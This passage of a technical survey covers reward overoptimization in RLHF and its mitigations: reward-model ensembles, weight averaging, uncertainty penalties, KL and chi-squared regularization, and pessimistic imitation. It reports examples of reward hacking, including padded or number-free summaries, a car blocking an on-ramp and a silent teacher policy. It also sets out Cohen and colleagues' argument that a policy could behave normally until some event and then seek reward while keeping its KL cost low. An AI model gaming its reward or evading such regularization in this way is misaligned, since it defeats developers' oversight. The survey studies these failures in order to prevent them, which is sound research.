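Suppose the fifth reward model in the table adds 5 points to every answer to this question. It now gives X 7.0 and Y 5.3, still preferring X by 1.7 points. The minimum score for X stays at 1.9, but the minimum for Y rises from 0.3 to 2.9, so worst-case optimization now picks Y. The variance penalty also switches to Y, which scores 3.09 against 1.00 for X, because the shift makes the members appear to disagree about X. Only the mean rule makes the same choice as before, since both averages rise by one point.

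Eisenstein and colleagues fix this by adding a small term to the training loss:

$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-)\big)^2$$

Here $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and rejected answers, and $\eta$ is a small positive constant. The term pushes the two scores towards opposite values, such as +1 and −1, so their midpoint is near zero for every reward model.

The same difficulty arises in inverse reward design, where changing the reference route reversed a worst-case planner's choice between the lava and the detour. The loss term in effect uses a typical answer from the comparison data as the reference point. This is similar to the reference point that worked best in Lavaland, which was the robot's average behaviour in training. However, the term acts only on prompts in the training data, so the members' zero points may not stay aligned on very different prompts.

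### Why pretraining matters more than fine-tuning

Gleave and Irving had suspected that their ensemble members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model. To test the effect of pretraining, Eisenstein and colleagues trained five copies of Google's T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in the random seed, which determined their starting weights and the sample of web text they saw. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that agree with the article.

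The 25 reward models were nearly equal in accuracy on held-out comparisons. The largest ones for Reddit summaries were right 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more when choosing the best of many answers. On the Reddit and assistant tasks, two reward models with different pretraining chose different answers from the same 16 more than half the time.

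The researchers then used one reward model to pick the best of several answers and scored its choice with the others. Reward models that shared its pretraining gave the choice higher scores than those with different pretraining. Reward models built on the same pretrained model therefore tend to overrate the same answers, and using larger models did not remove the difference in scores. A likely reason is that fine-tuning changes the features learned in pretraining much less than a new pretraining seed does.

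Ensembles whose members had different pretraining also gave better results. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n sampling with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the original policy 85.3% of the time. Averaging five such models with the same pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining raised it to 90%. In reinforcement learning, the score from a larger evaluation model sometimes fell while the training reward rose. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles with different pretraining.

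These results support Gleave and Irving's conjecture, although they concern the quality of the chosen answers rather than how well disagreement predicts error. The remedy is also expensive, because it requires pretraining five language models to produce a single reward, which few people can do.

The rule for combining the scores mattered less. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum worse overall. Subtracting the standard deviation did slightly better than the mean only for the smaller reward models on Reddit summaries. In Coste and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels, by contrast, using the mean led to overoptimization. The artificial noise may explain the difference, because it made their reward models disagree more from the start. Together, the two studies support using several reward models more strongly than they support combining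 them pessimistically.

### Faults that every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways in which the trained policies had changed, and found five faults that even ensembles with different pretraining had not prevented:

- The assistant started to answer in lists. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the comparisons had this format, but about half of the answers did after training.
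- Reddit summaries became twice as long, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.
- Reddit summaries also copied more from the post. The longest sequence of characters they shared with it doubled.
- News summaries trained for factual consistency became much shorter.
- News summaries also left out numbers. A summary without figures can't get a figure wrong.

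All these answers are like Z in the table. The members of an ensemble mostly disagree near the boundary between good and bad answers, where small differences determine which answer scores higher. Far from the training data, they can all extrapolate the same slight preference, such as the preference for longer summaries.

An evaluator trained on the same comparisons as the reward models can share their biases and miss such faults. One of the study's evaluators was a larger T5 model fine-tuned on the same comparisons. The other, Google's PaLM 2, had not been trained on those comparisons and judged answers from a written prompt, and it detected more reward hacking.

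The experiments by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues are old, and their policies were tiny by current standards. Both teams collected all their comparisons before training started. Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would help as much when developers keep collecting comparisons on the policy's new answers and retrain the reward model, as many RLHF projects already did at the time.

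### Sharing most of the network

Using an ensemble of five reward models means keeping all five in memory and running each one on every answer the policy produces. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) reduced the memory and computation needed by giving one language model three heads and using the lowest of their scores. They trained the shared network as well as the heads.

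Their policy and reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold reward model had 6.7 billion. Over long PPO runs, the three-headed model reached gold scores similar to an ensemble of three complete reward models, and both avoided much of the overoptimization that occurred with a single reward model. The three-headed model needed one pass through the comparisons, while the researchers trained each separate model for three passes.

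This result need not conflict with Eisenstein and colleagues' findings. The heads share even more than a pretrained model, but Ahmed and colleagues compared them only with reward models that also shared their pretraining. They chose three members because they understood Coste and colleagues to have found no gain from a fourth or fifth, but Coste and colleagues report a noticeable gap between three and four. A larger full ensemble might therefore have done better than the three heads.

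The Bayesian last layer also takes little compute. Hahami and colleagues note that it requires one pass through the reward model and a calculation that grows with the square of the embedding's length. For an embedding of 4,096 numbers, the calculation takes about 17 million multiplications, a fraction of a percent of what a 7-billion-parameter model performs for a single token.

Its uncertainty also grows with distance from the data, which is what the five faults seem to call for. Whether it grows fast enough is another matter. Suppose a reward model has learned from 100 comparisons that every extra 100 words are worth one point, and the two answers in each comparison differed by exactly 100 words. An answer that is $z$ hundred words longer than the zero point scores $z$. With a prior of strength 1, its variance is $z^2/101$. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the penalized reward is

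$$z-\frac{z^2}{202}$$

which keeps rising until $z=101$, or about 10,000 words. More comparisons of the same kind would raise this limit, because they make the model more certain of a relationship that holds only over the lengths it has seen.

### Averaging weights

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, a paper from Google DeepMind, combine reward models by averaging their weights instead of their scores. They start from one pretrained language model and fine-tune $M$ reward models on the same comparisons, with slightly different settings and the data in a different order each time. They may also start the runs from different checkpoints of the instruction-following stage. The final reward model then has the weights

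$$\phi_{\text{WARM}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\phi_m$$

and costs no more to run than any one of them.

Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually produces nonsense, because the same feature may sit in different places in each. It works here because fine-tuning from a shared pretrained model keeps the networks close together. Ramé and colleagues checked that the accuracy of a network between two fine-tuned ones is at least as high as the corresponding average of their accuracies:

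$$\text{Acc}\big((1-\lambda)\phi_1+\lambda\phi_2\big)\;\ge\;(1-\lambda)\,\text{Acc}(\phi_1)+\lambda\,\text{Acc}(\phi_2)$$

for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. This property, linear mode connectivity, does not hold for networks trained from scratch, even if they begin with the same random weights.

Weight averaging also reduces the influence of wrong labels. Each run memorizes mislabelled comparisons differently, while the generally useful features appear in all of them. Suppose a feature's effect is the product of two weights in successive layers. A useful feature has both weights at 1 in all four runs, so averaging preserves its full effect. A memorized error has both weights at 1 in one run and at 0 in the other three. Averaging the four runs' scores leaves a quarter of the error's effect. Averaging their weights leaves a sixteenth, because each of the two weights becomes a quarter.

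In summarization experiments, a policy trained on a weight-averaged reward model beat one trained on a single reward model 79.4% of the time, according to the experiment's stand-in for human preferences. Averaging more reward models gave better results and delayed the collapse in the policy's measured quality during training.

But WARM depends on the shared pretraining that Eisenstein and colleagues identified as a source of shared errors. It also returns a single score that doesn't show whether the original reward models agreed about an answer, so a developer can't use it to penalize disagreement. WARM makes the proxy more reliable without making the policy cautious, so it is a weaker counterpart to the Berkeley idea than penalizing variance or taking the minimum reward.

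### One formula for the three rules

In June 2026, Hahami and colleagues derived all three of Coste and colleagues' rules from one expression. They start from a probability distribution $p(r)$ over the reward of an answer. An ensemble provides a rough version of it, with equal probability on each member's score. Then they imagine an opponent who may replace $p$ with any other distribution $Q$ to make the average reward as low as possible, but who pays $\beta$ for each unit of KL divergence from $p$. The cautious reward is the result of the opponent's best move:

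$$\tilde r=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}$$

To solve this, let $Z=\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ and define the distribution $Q^*(r)=p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/Z$, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Taking logarithms gives $r=-\beta\log(Q^*/p)-\beta\log Z$. Substituting this for $r$ in the average turns the expression in braces into

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)-\beta\log Z$$

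Only the KL term depends on $Q$, and its lowest value is zero, when $Q=Q^*$. The cautious reward is therefore

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

If $\beta$ is very large, any change to $p$ is too expensive for the opponent, and $\tilde r$ is the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, changes become free, so the opponent puts all the probability on the lowest score and $\tilde r$ is the minimum. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, then $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]=\exp(-\mu/\beta+\sigma^2/2\beta^2)$, and the formula becomes

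$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

This is uncertainty-weighted optimization with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$. The coefficient of 0.5 in the example with X, Y and Z corresponds to $\beta=1$. The next table applies the exact formula and its normal version to the first two answers.

| $\beta$ | Equivalent $\lambda$ | X, exact | Y, exact | Y, normal version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 2.00 | 2.44 | 2.44 |
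| 1 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.68 | 1.89 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 1.92 | 0.32 | −58.5 |

The exact formula picks Y when $\beta$ is above about 1.6 and X when it is below. When $\beta$ is 0.01, the exact formula gives Y a value close to its lowest score, 0.3, while the normal version gives −58.5, far below any score in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues warn about this but still recommend the normal version as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores is too few to estimate the finer shape of the distribution.

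Hahami and colleagues also propose setting the opponent's $\beta$ equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty, so developers have one fewer constant to tune. This makes some sense, because a policy that stays close to the reference policy needs less caution. But Coste and colleagues got good results with a KL coefficient of 0.01, which would imply $\lambda=50$, while they weighted the ensemble's variance by $\lambda=0.1$. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two constants serve different purposes and need not be equal. Their paper contains the derivation but no training runs, so it is unknown whether the proposed setting works.

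The derivation has another branch, which leads to the opposite advice. It uses the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty, with the reference policy as the prior, and averages over the uncertain reward without an opponent. The result is

$$\tilde r=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

which is never lower than the mean. With $\beta=1$, Y scores 2.85, more than its average of 2.5, because the exponential gives its four high scores more weight than the low one. Uncertainty alone therefore does not lead to caution, and on this reading it makes an answer more attractive. In inverse reward design, too, a posterior over lava made no difference until the planner became risk-averse. In both cases the caution comes from a separate decision about how to handle uncertainty.

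### Uncertainty in group comparisons

Much recent training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead of PPO. GRPO samples a group of answers to a prompt and compares their rewards. If the group's rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, has the advantage $A_i=(r_i-\mu)/\sigma$. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

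One wrong score can therefore affect the whole group. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a user asks for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8, and a long answer full of bold text and buzzwords scores 20. The four answers in the group average 9. The long answer gets an advantage of +1.66 and the good one gets −0.15, so training makes the good answer less likely.

Their method, published in June 2026, gives less weight to answers with an uncertain reward. It converts the width of each answer's reward interval into a noise variance $s_i^2$. Subtracting the average noise variance from the group's variance leaves an estimate $s^2$ of the real variation in quality, and the new advantage is

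$$\tilde A_i=\frac{s^2}{s^2+s_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{s}$$

Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the long answer and 1 for each of the others. The group's variance is about 44 and the average noise variance is about 26, so $s^2$ is about 18. The long answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40. The good answer's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to −0.22, so the method now discourages it slightly more. This happens because $\mu$ is still the ordinary average, which the inflated score of 20 has pulled up to 9. An obvious remedy would be to weight the average by reliability as well.

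The method also treats uncertain low scores differently from the ensemble rules. A variance penalty lowers the score of an uncertain answer whatever its reward. Pan and colleagues' formula instead moves the answer's advantage towards zero, whether it is positive or negative, so it penalises an answer with an uncertain low score less. The policy therefore learns less from uncertain answers, but the formula doesn't particularly discourage them.

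The published results measure how well the reward model predicts ratings. For each method, Pan and colleagues took the half of the test examples on which it was most confident and calculated how much of the variation in ratings its predictions explained. Their method explained 54.3% on HelpSteer, a dataset of helpfulness ratings, compared with 52.7% for the best alternative and 35.7% when half the examples were chosen at random. The corresponding figures were 79.4%, 77.0% and 56.3% on a general feedback dataset, and 98.5%, 95.5% and 85.0% on a safety dataset.

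These figures show that the intervals identify reliable predictions on data like the training data. In the abstract, Pan and colleagues also claim less reward hacking, but they report no reinforcement learning results and leave wider tests of online RLHF to future work.

### Tests from 2026

*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) compared several of these methods in PPO runs with a 1.1-billion-parameter model. It used ensembles of four reward models for each of Coste and colleagues' rules and three reward models for WARM. Fu and Xue's own method averages weights within a single reward model. It copies certain layers eight times, trains the copies to specialize in different inputs, and merges them back into an ordinary network.

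In its two larger configurations, the merged model generally led to higher gold scores than the three ensemble rules and WARM. Its gold scores still declined after peaking, but they stayed well above those of a single ordinary reward model. The comparison is weak evidence for ranking the methods. Fu and Xue trained their gold reward model on the same preference data as the proxies, and Eisenstein and colleagues had found that such an evaluator misses some reward hacking. The reward models were also inaccurate. In a separate test on helpfulness comparisons, the ordinary one chose the preferred answer 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and the three ensemble rules were right about 55% of the time.

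*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) contains a clearer negative result, on school mathematics problems with known answers. A Qwen model in training wrote solutions, and four models judged whether each one was good. The judges were the Qwen model itself and three fixed models from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. Judges from four organizations should differ more than five copies of T5 trained with different seeds. The reward was the average log probability that the judges assigned to "Yes". The reward curve was smoother than with a single judge, and accuracy improved at first, but with further training accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

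The experiment did not test the minimum or a variance penalty. But averaging logarithms already gives a lower reward than averaging probabilities when the judges disagree. If three judges give a solution a 90% chance of being good and the fourth gives it 1%, the ordinary average is 68%, while the average of the logarithms corresponds to only 29%. One low score could therefore lower the reward a lot, yet the policy still found ways to raise it without solving more problems.

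## Staying close to known behaviour instead of estimating uncertainty

A developer can make a policy cautious without estimating where its reward is uncertain. She can limit how far training moves it from the reference policy, because the reward model was trained and tested mostly on behaviour like that policy's. The KL penalty in RLHF does this. In 2024, researchers described several ways it can fail, and a group at Berkeley proposed a different penalty with a guarantee about the true reward.

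### What the KL penalty assumes

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) showed that training with the KL penalty moves the policy towards the reference policy reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. If two answers have the same reward, training leaves their relative odds unchanged. An answer that was ten times less likely than another needs $\beta\log 10$ more reward to become equally likely, whatever made it rare. Using the penalty therefore assumes that the reference policy's probabilities are a good guide to which answers are safe, and that they are equally good for every prompt.

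The penalty can block a good change. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.2, so one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by $e^5$, or about 148. The reference policy solves a mathematics problem once in 10,000 attempts, and an infallible checker gives a correct solution 1 point and anything else 0. The best policy under the penalty still solves the problem only 1.5% of the time. The reward here is certain, but the formula has no term for that certainty.

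The same penalty can fail to prevent a bad change. Suppose 20% of the reference policy's answers to some question are flattering, and a biased reward model scores them one point higher than the rest. Training can raise the share of flattering answers to 97%. The KL divergence is only about 1.5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), because flattery was already common. The penalty subtracts 0.29 points of reward, but the higher scores add 0.77.

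### Rare answers with very large errors

A policy can also exploit the KL penalty by misbehaving very rarely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and shows that the outcome depends on how often the error is extremely large. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

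For example, suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. One policy behaves like the reference policy 99% of the time and otherwise gives answers whose errors exceed 1,000. Its average proxy reward rises by at least 10 points, and its KL divergence is 0.15. Another policy departs from the reference policy only once in 10,000 answers, but with errors above 100,000. Its reward rises by at least as much, and its KL divergence is only 0.0024. The ordinary answers of both policies are no better than the reference policy's.

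If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' result for independent, well-behaved noise.

Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score very highly. The best scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3 for the chat model. A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points but diverge from the chat model by more than 13 nats, so exploiting it would not be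 worthwhile.

The measurements suggest that those reward models did not have this fault, although light-tailed scores are only indirect evidence of light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues also point out that training might not find the low-divergence policies, and that a bounded reward rules them out. A unit test that awards 0 or 1 is bounded, although a policy can still exploit errors in the test. The favourable result depends on errors being independent of the true reward, which Kwa and colleagues doubt is the case in practice.

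### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from an idea similar to the one in *Inverse Reward Design*, which Dragan co-wrote. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it matches what they want over the behaviour they have in mind. In their traffic example, the designer wants short commutes and rewards a high average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But a self-driving car trained on this reward stops on the on-ramp, so that highway traffic can move faster while the cars behind it never arrive.

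Laidlaw and colleagues call a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that occur under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This definition of a proxy excludes rewards that were never sensible, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, but allows a proxy to be wrong by any amount in situations the reference policy never reaches. A learned reward can also qualify, since $r$ is at least 0.9 if its mean squared error is at most a tenth of the true reward's variance.

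The definition leads to a guarantee. Let $Z$ be the true reward and $\tilde Z$ the proxy, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. For any policy $\pi$ that does only things the reference policy sometimes does,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[Z]\;\ge\;\frac1r\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde Z]-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big),\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{ref}}}-1\Big]$$

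Here $\mu$ is the occupancy measure, the share of time a policy spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. The proof uses $\tilde Z-rZ$, the part of the proxy that the true reward does not account for, which has variance $1-r^2$ under the reference policy. A change of policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so it can raise the average of this part by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Any further gain in proxy reward must come from a gain in true reward.

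Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose maximizing the proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with

$$\lambda=\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. For $r=0.9$ the strength is $0.44\sigma$, and for $r=0.5$ it is $0.87\sigma$, about twice as much. With $r=0$ it would be $\sigma$, which is enough to make every change to the policy unprofitable.

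Best-of-n sampling shows what these strengths mean in practice. Its $\chi^2$ divergence from the reference policy is $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$. If the proxy scores follow a normal distribution, the guarantee gives the following gains, in standard deviations:

| Answers drawn | Gain in proxy reward | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | Guaranteed true gain, $r=0.9$ | Guaranteed true gain, $r=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
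| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.69 | 0.66 | −1.13 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.02 | −0.61 | −7.14 |

A negative entry means that the true reward could have fallen, not that it did. With $r=0.9$ and harmless random errors, 100 answers would raise the true reward by about 2.3. The guarantee also has to cover errors concentrated among the highest-scoring answers, which is where overoptimization occurs. A developer with a trustworthy estimate of $r$ could use a table like this to decide how many answers to draw.

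### Why χ² and why visited states

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, and the $\chi^2$ divergence averages the ratio itself. An answer that becomes a million times as likely counts as 13.8 in the first average and about a million in the second. In the heavy-tailed example, as the misbehaviour becomes rarer and more extreme, the KL divergence falls from 0.15 to 0.0024 while the $\chi^2$ divergence rises from 100,000 to 10 million.

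Under the KL penalty, an answer's probability grows exponentially with its reward. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty, the best policy for a single prompt drops the lowest-scoring answers and gives each of the rest a probability ratio that rises linearly with its reward, so a large error in the reward increases an answer's probability much less. A developer could also use these linear weights to choose from a pool of sampled answers, as a more cautious form of best-of-n sampling that doesn't always return the top scorer.

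Audrey Huang and colleagues had already proposed replacing KL with $\chi^2$ for language models in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024). Laidlaw and colleagues describe that work as mainly theoretical and concerned with learning directly from preference data.

The other change is to compare the states that two policies visit instead of the actions they choose. Suppose a car has a 1% chance of leaving the road at each step under the reference policy and a 2% chance under the trained one, and can't return. The KL divergence between the two policies' actions is only 0.004 for each step on the road. But after 100 steps, 37% of cars are still on the road under the reference policy and 13% under the trained one. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty of this general kind on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

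For a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, comparing actions and comparing visited states give the same divergence, so only the change from KL to $\chi^2$ matters. The two comparisons differ when a language model holds a long conversation or uses tools, because its earlier actions affect which states it visits later.

### Tests in simulators and on a language model

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on a language model and in four simulated environments. One was the traffic simulator. In the second, a policy set lockdown rules during a pandemic, with a proxy reward that left out political costs. In the third, a policy gave insulin to a patient with diabetes, with a proxy that favoured saving money on insulin. The fourth was a gridworld in which a robot had to water tomatoes but also earned proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes looked watered.

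The researchers couldn't calculate the divergence between the states the two policies visit exactly in most of these environments, so they estimated it from the output of a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish the trained policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. They call the method occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO). The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty strength, where higher is better. For visited states, it uses the better of two versions, one that includes actions and one that doesn't.

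| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, visited states | $\chi^2$, visited states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 7.07 | 9.17 |

Optimizing the proxy without a penalty was disastrous in all four environments. Penalizing differences in visited states worked better than penalizing differences in actions in all four, and accounts for most of the improvement in the pandemic and insulin tasks. Replacing KL divergence with $\chi^2$ divergence helped in three of the four.

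In the language model test, the policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy reward model had 70 million, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters supplied the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. The trained policy scored 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best $\chi^2$ penalty, a small difference. The $\chi^2$ penalty was much easier to tune, because it improved on the reference policy at all five strengths from 0.0008 to 0.08, while the KL penalty did so only at 0.025 and 0.08.

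The $\chi^2$ penalty also gave more consistent results than the KL penalty. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the five policies trained with $\chi^2$ beat the reference policy between 52.0% and 54.0% of the time. The range for KL was 11.9% to 53.8%, because one of the five runs ended in reward hacking. The policy was small even for 2024 and answered single prompts. The experiments did not include a language model agent, for which comparing visited states should matter most.

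Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength, which a developer can't do. In all four simulated environments, the best $\chi^2$ run used a strength of $0.2\sigma$. By their formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.98.

### The worst true reward with the same correlation

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, April 2026) uses the correlation to define a set of candidate rewards. The set contains every possible true reward that, under the reference policy, has correlation $r$ with the proxy and a fixed mean and variance. The policy then maximizes its reward under the worst candidate, which is worst-case optimization without an ensemble.

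The worst candidate has an exact formula. Any reward in the set, once rescaled, equals $r\tilde Z+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,W$, where $W$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy under the reference policy. Nothing else restricts $W$, so the worst candidate makes it as low as possible where the new policy goes. The objective becomes

$$\max_\pi\; r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde Z]-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde Z]^2}$$

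The main difference from ORPO is the subtraction under the second root. It means that the part of the policy's movement that comes from doing more of what the proxy rewards no longer counts as a risk. For 16 answers and $r=0.9$, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.66 to 0.70. With $r=0.5$ it rises from −1.13 to −0.88, which still doesn't guarantee improvement.

A second version assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with non-negative weights. This assumption excludes many implausible candidate rewards, and a developer can read the worst candidate's weights to see which feature the policy neglects.

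Liu and colleagues ran the same five tasks with five random seeds each. Of the policies they compared, the general version of their method had the best worst-case reward, and its true reward was competitive with ORPO's. The linear version did best when the worst case was limited to weighted sums of the proxy's features, but did worse when the true reward had features missing from the proxy. On the language model task, an ensemble of reward models improved the true reward only slightly over the reference policy and had a lower worst-case reward than their method.

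They also tested the traffic and pandemic policies on 1,000 sampled rewards at each of several correlations. Their general version had a higher average and a lower variance than ORPO over a wide range. This is better evidence of robustness than the worst-case scores, because their method was trained to maximize what those scores measure.

Part of ORPO's weakness came from its discriminator. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO policies still reached situations the reference policy never reached, and that training the discriminator for longer reduced this. Their theoretical bound on the discriminator's average error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. They also left out trajectories with these situations when calculating worst-case rewards, since the worst candidate could make those rewards arbitrarily low.

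The correlation is still hard to choose. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case reward, which was 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for insulin, and 0.4 for both the tomatoes and the language model. The strength that worked best for Laidlaw and colleagues corresponds to a correlation of 0.98 in all four simulated environments. At least one of these procedures must be picking a convenient setting rather than measuring how well the proxy matches the true reward.

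### Correlation compared with a posterior

Inverse reward design also plans for the worst of the true rewards that the proxy leaves possible, but it needs a prior over true rewards and a model of how the developer chose the proxy from the possible ones. Liu and colleagues' method needs only samples of the reference policy's behaviour, the proxy's scores for them, and $r$, so they don't have to train a policy for every alternative proxy.

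However, $r$ depends on the true reward, which nobody observes. A developer could estimate it by having careful judges score a few hundred of the reference policy's answers and comparing their scores with the reward model's. The estimate would inherit any bias the judges have and would depend on which answers she used. In the example of the developer whose better answers were always longer, the correlation over her collection is 1, so the formula sets the penalty to zero. She would notice the problem only if her sample included some of the reference policy's padded answers.

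The methods also treat unfamiliar things differently. If the reference policy never enters lava, its correlation with the proxy doesn't limit how bad lava can be. The worst candidate reward can then make lava infinitely bad, and the learned policy will avoid it no matter what else it has to give up. In inverse reward design, the prior limits how bad lava can be. If the lowest possible weight is −10, a cautious robot will cross one cell of lava to save more than ten steps.

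Unlike the correlation set, a posterior also assigns probabilities, so a planner can use a less cautious rule than planning for the worst case. Liu and colleagues plan for the worst member of the correlation set.

### When the reference policy is itself a guess

All these penalties treat the reference policy as safe. But a language model's reference policy predicts how people write, and it can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes the KL penalty unreliable for very capable systems. Russell co-wrote the paper, and Cohen was also at Berkeley.

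Suppose a model learns from the behaviour of people who would never take a certain action, but gives that action a probability of 1%. The model still imitates them closely, with a KL divergence from the people to the model of only 0.01. A trained policy that behaves exactly like the model has a divergence of zero from the model, but its divergence from the people is infinite because it sometimes does something they would never do.

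An ideal Bayesian predictor has to give such actions some probability. In a situation unlike anything in its data, it can't rule out that people would suddenly behave differently, and it gives simple changes of behaviour more probability than complicated ones. Cohen and colleagues formalize simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program. "Act as before until event $E$, then maximize reward" is a short addition to any program that imitates people. If it takes $\Delta$ extra bits, the predictor gives it at least roughly $2^{-\Delta}$ of its probability. A policy can therefore switch to near-optimal reward-seeking after $E$ while keeping its total KL divergence from the predictor to at most about $\Delta$ bits.

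With $\Delta=20$, for example, the limit is about 14 nats, however long the policy then continues. More training data hardly helps. Simple events that have never happened before become rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows extremely slowly.

They looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model. A policy played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. Mixtral played the student and served as the reference policy. Each conversation had 256 tokens and a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies earned a neutral 0.5. The policy used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself predicted more of them.

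With 10 nats, the teacher did this less consistently. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, still preferred the original model's conversations to those of the 10-nat policy 85% of the time, and to those of the 20-nat policy 89% of the time. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly respond to a student with silence. In longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence, silence was at least as frequent. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence of a conversation rather than the average per token.

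The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that a policy can push a predictor into a simple, unwanted pattern with little penalty, but the harm was limited to bad teaching. The theorem also concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor, which no computer can run, while the experiment used Mixtral.

The proposed remedy is to regularize to a more pessimistic imitation of trusted people. The imitation uses a set of plausible models of those people and gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another gives them 50% each, the imitation assigns 50% and 30%. It asks a person for help with the remaining 20% probability. If the set includes a correct model of the people, an action they would never take has probability zero, and no policy with a finite KL penalty can take it.

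This approach applies worst-case optimization to uncertainty about trusted behaviour instead of uncertainty about the reward. In theory, requests for help become rare over time, but nobody knows how to compute the imitation efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of language models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the ensemble might leave out a plausible model that matters.

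## Asking for feedback where the reward is uncertain

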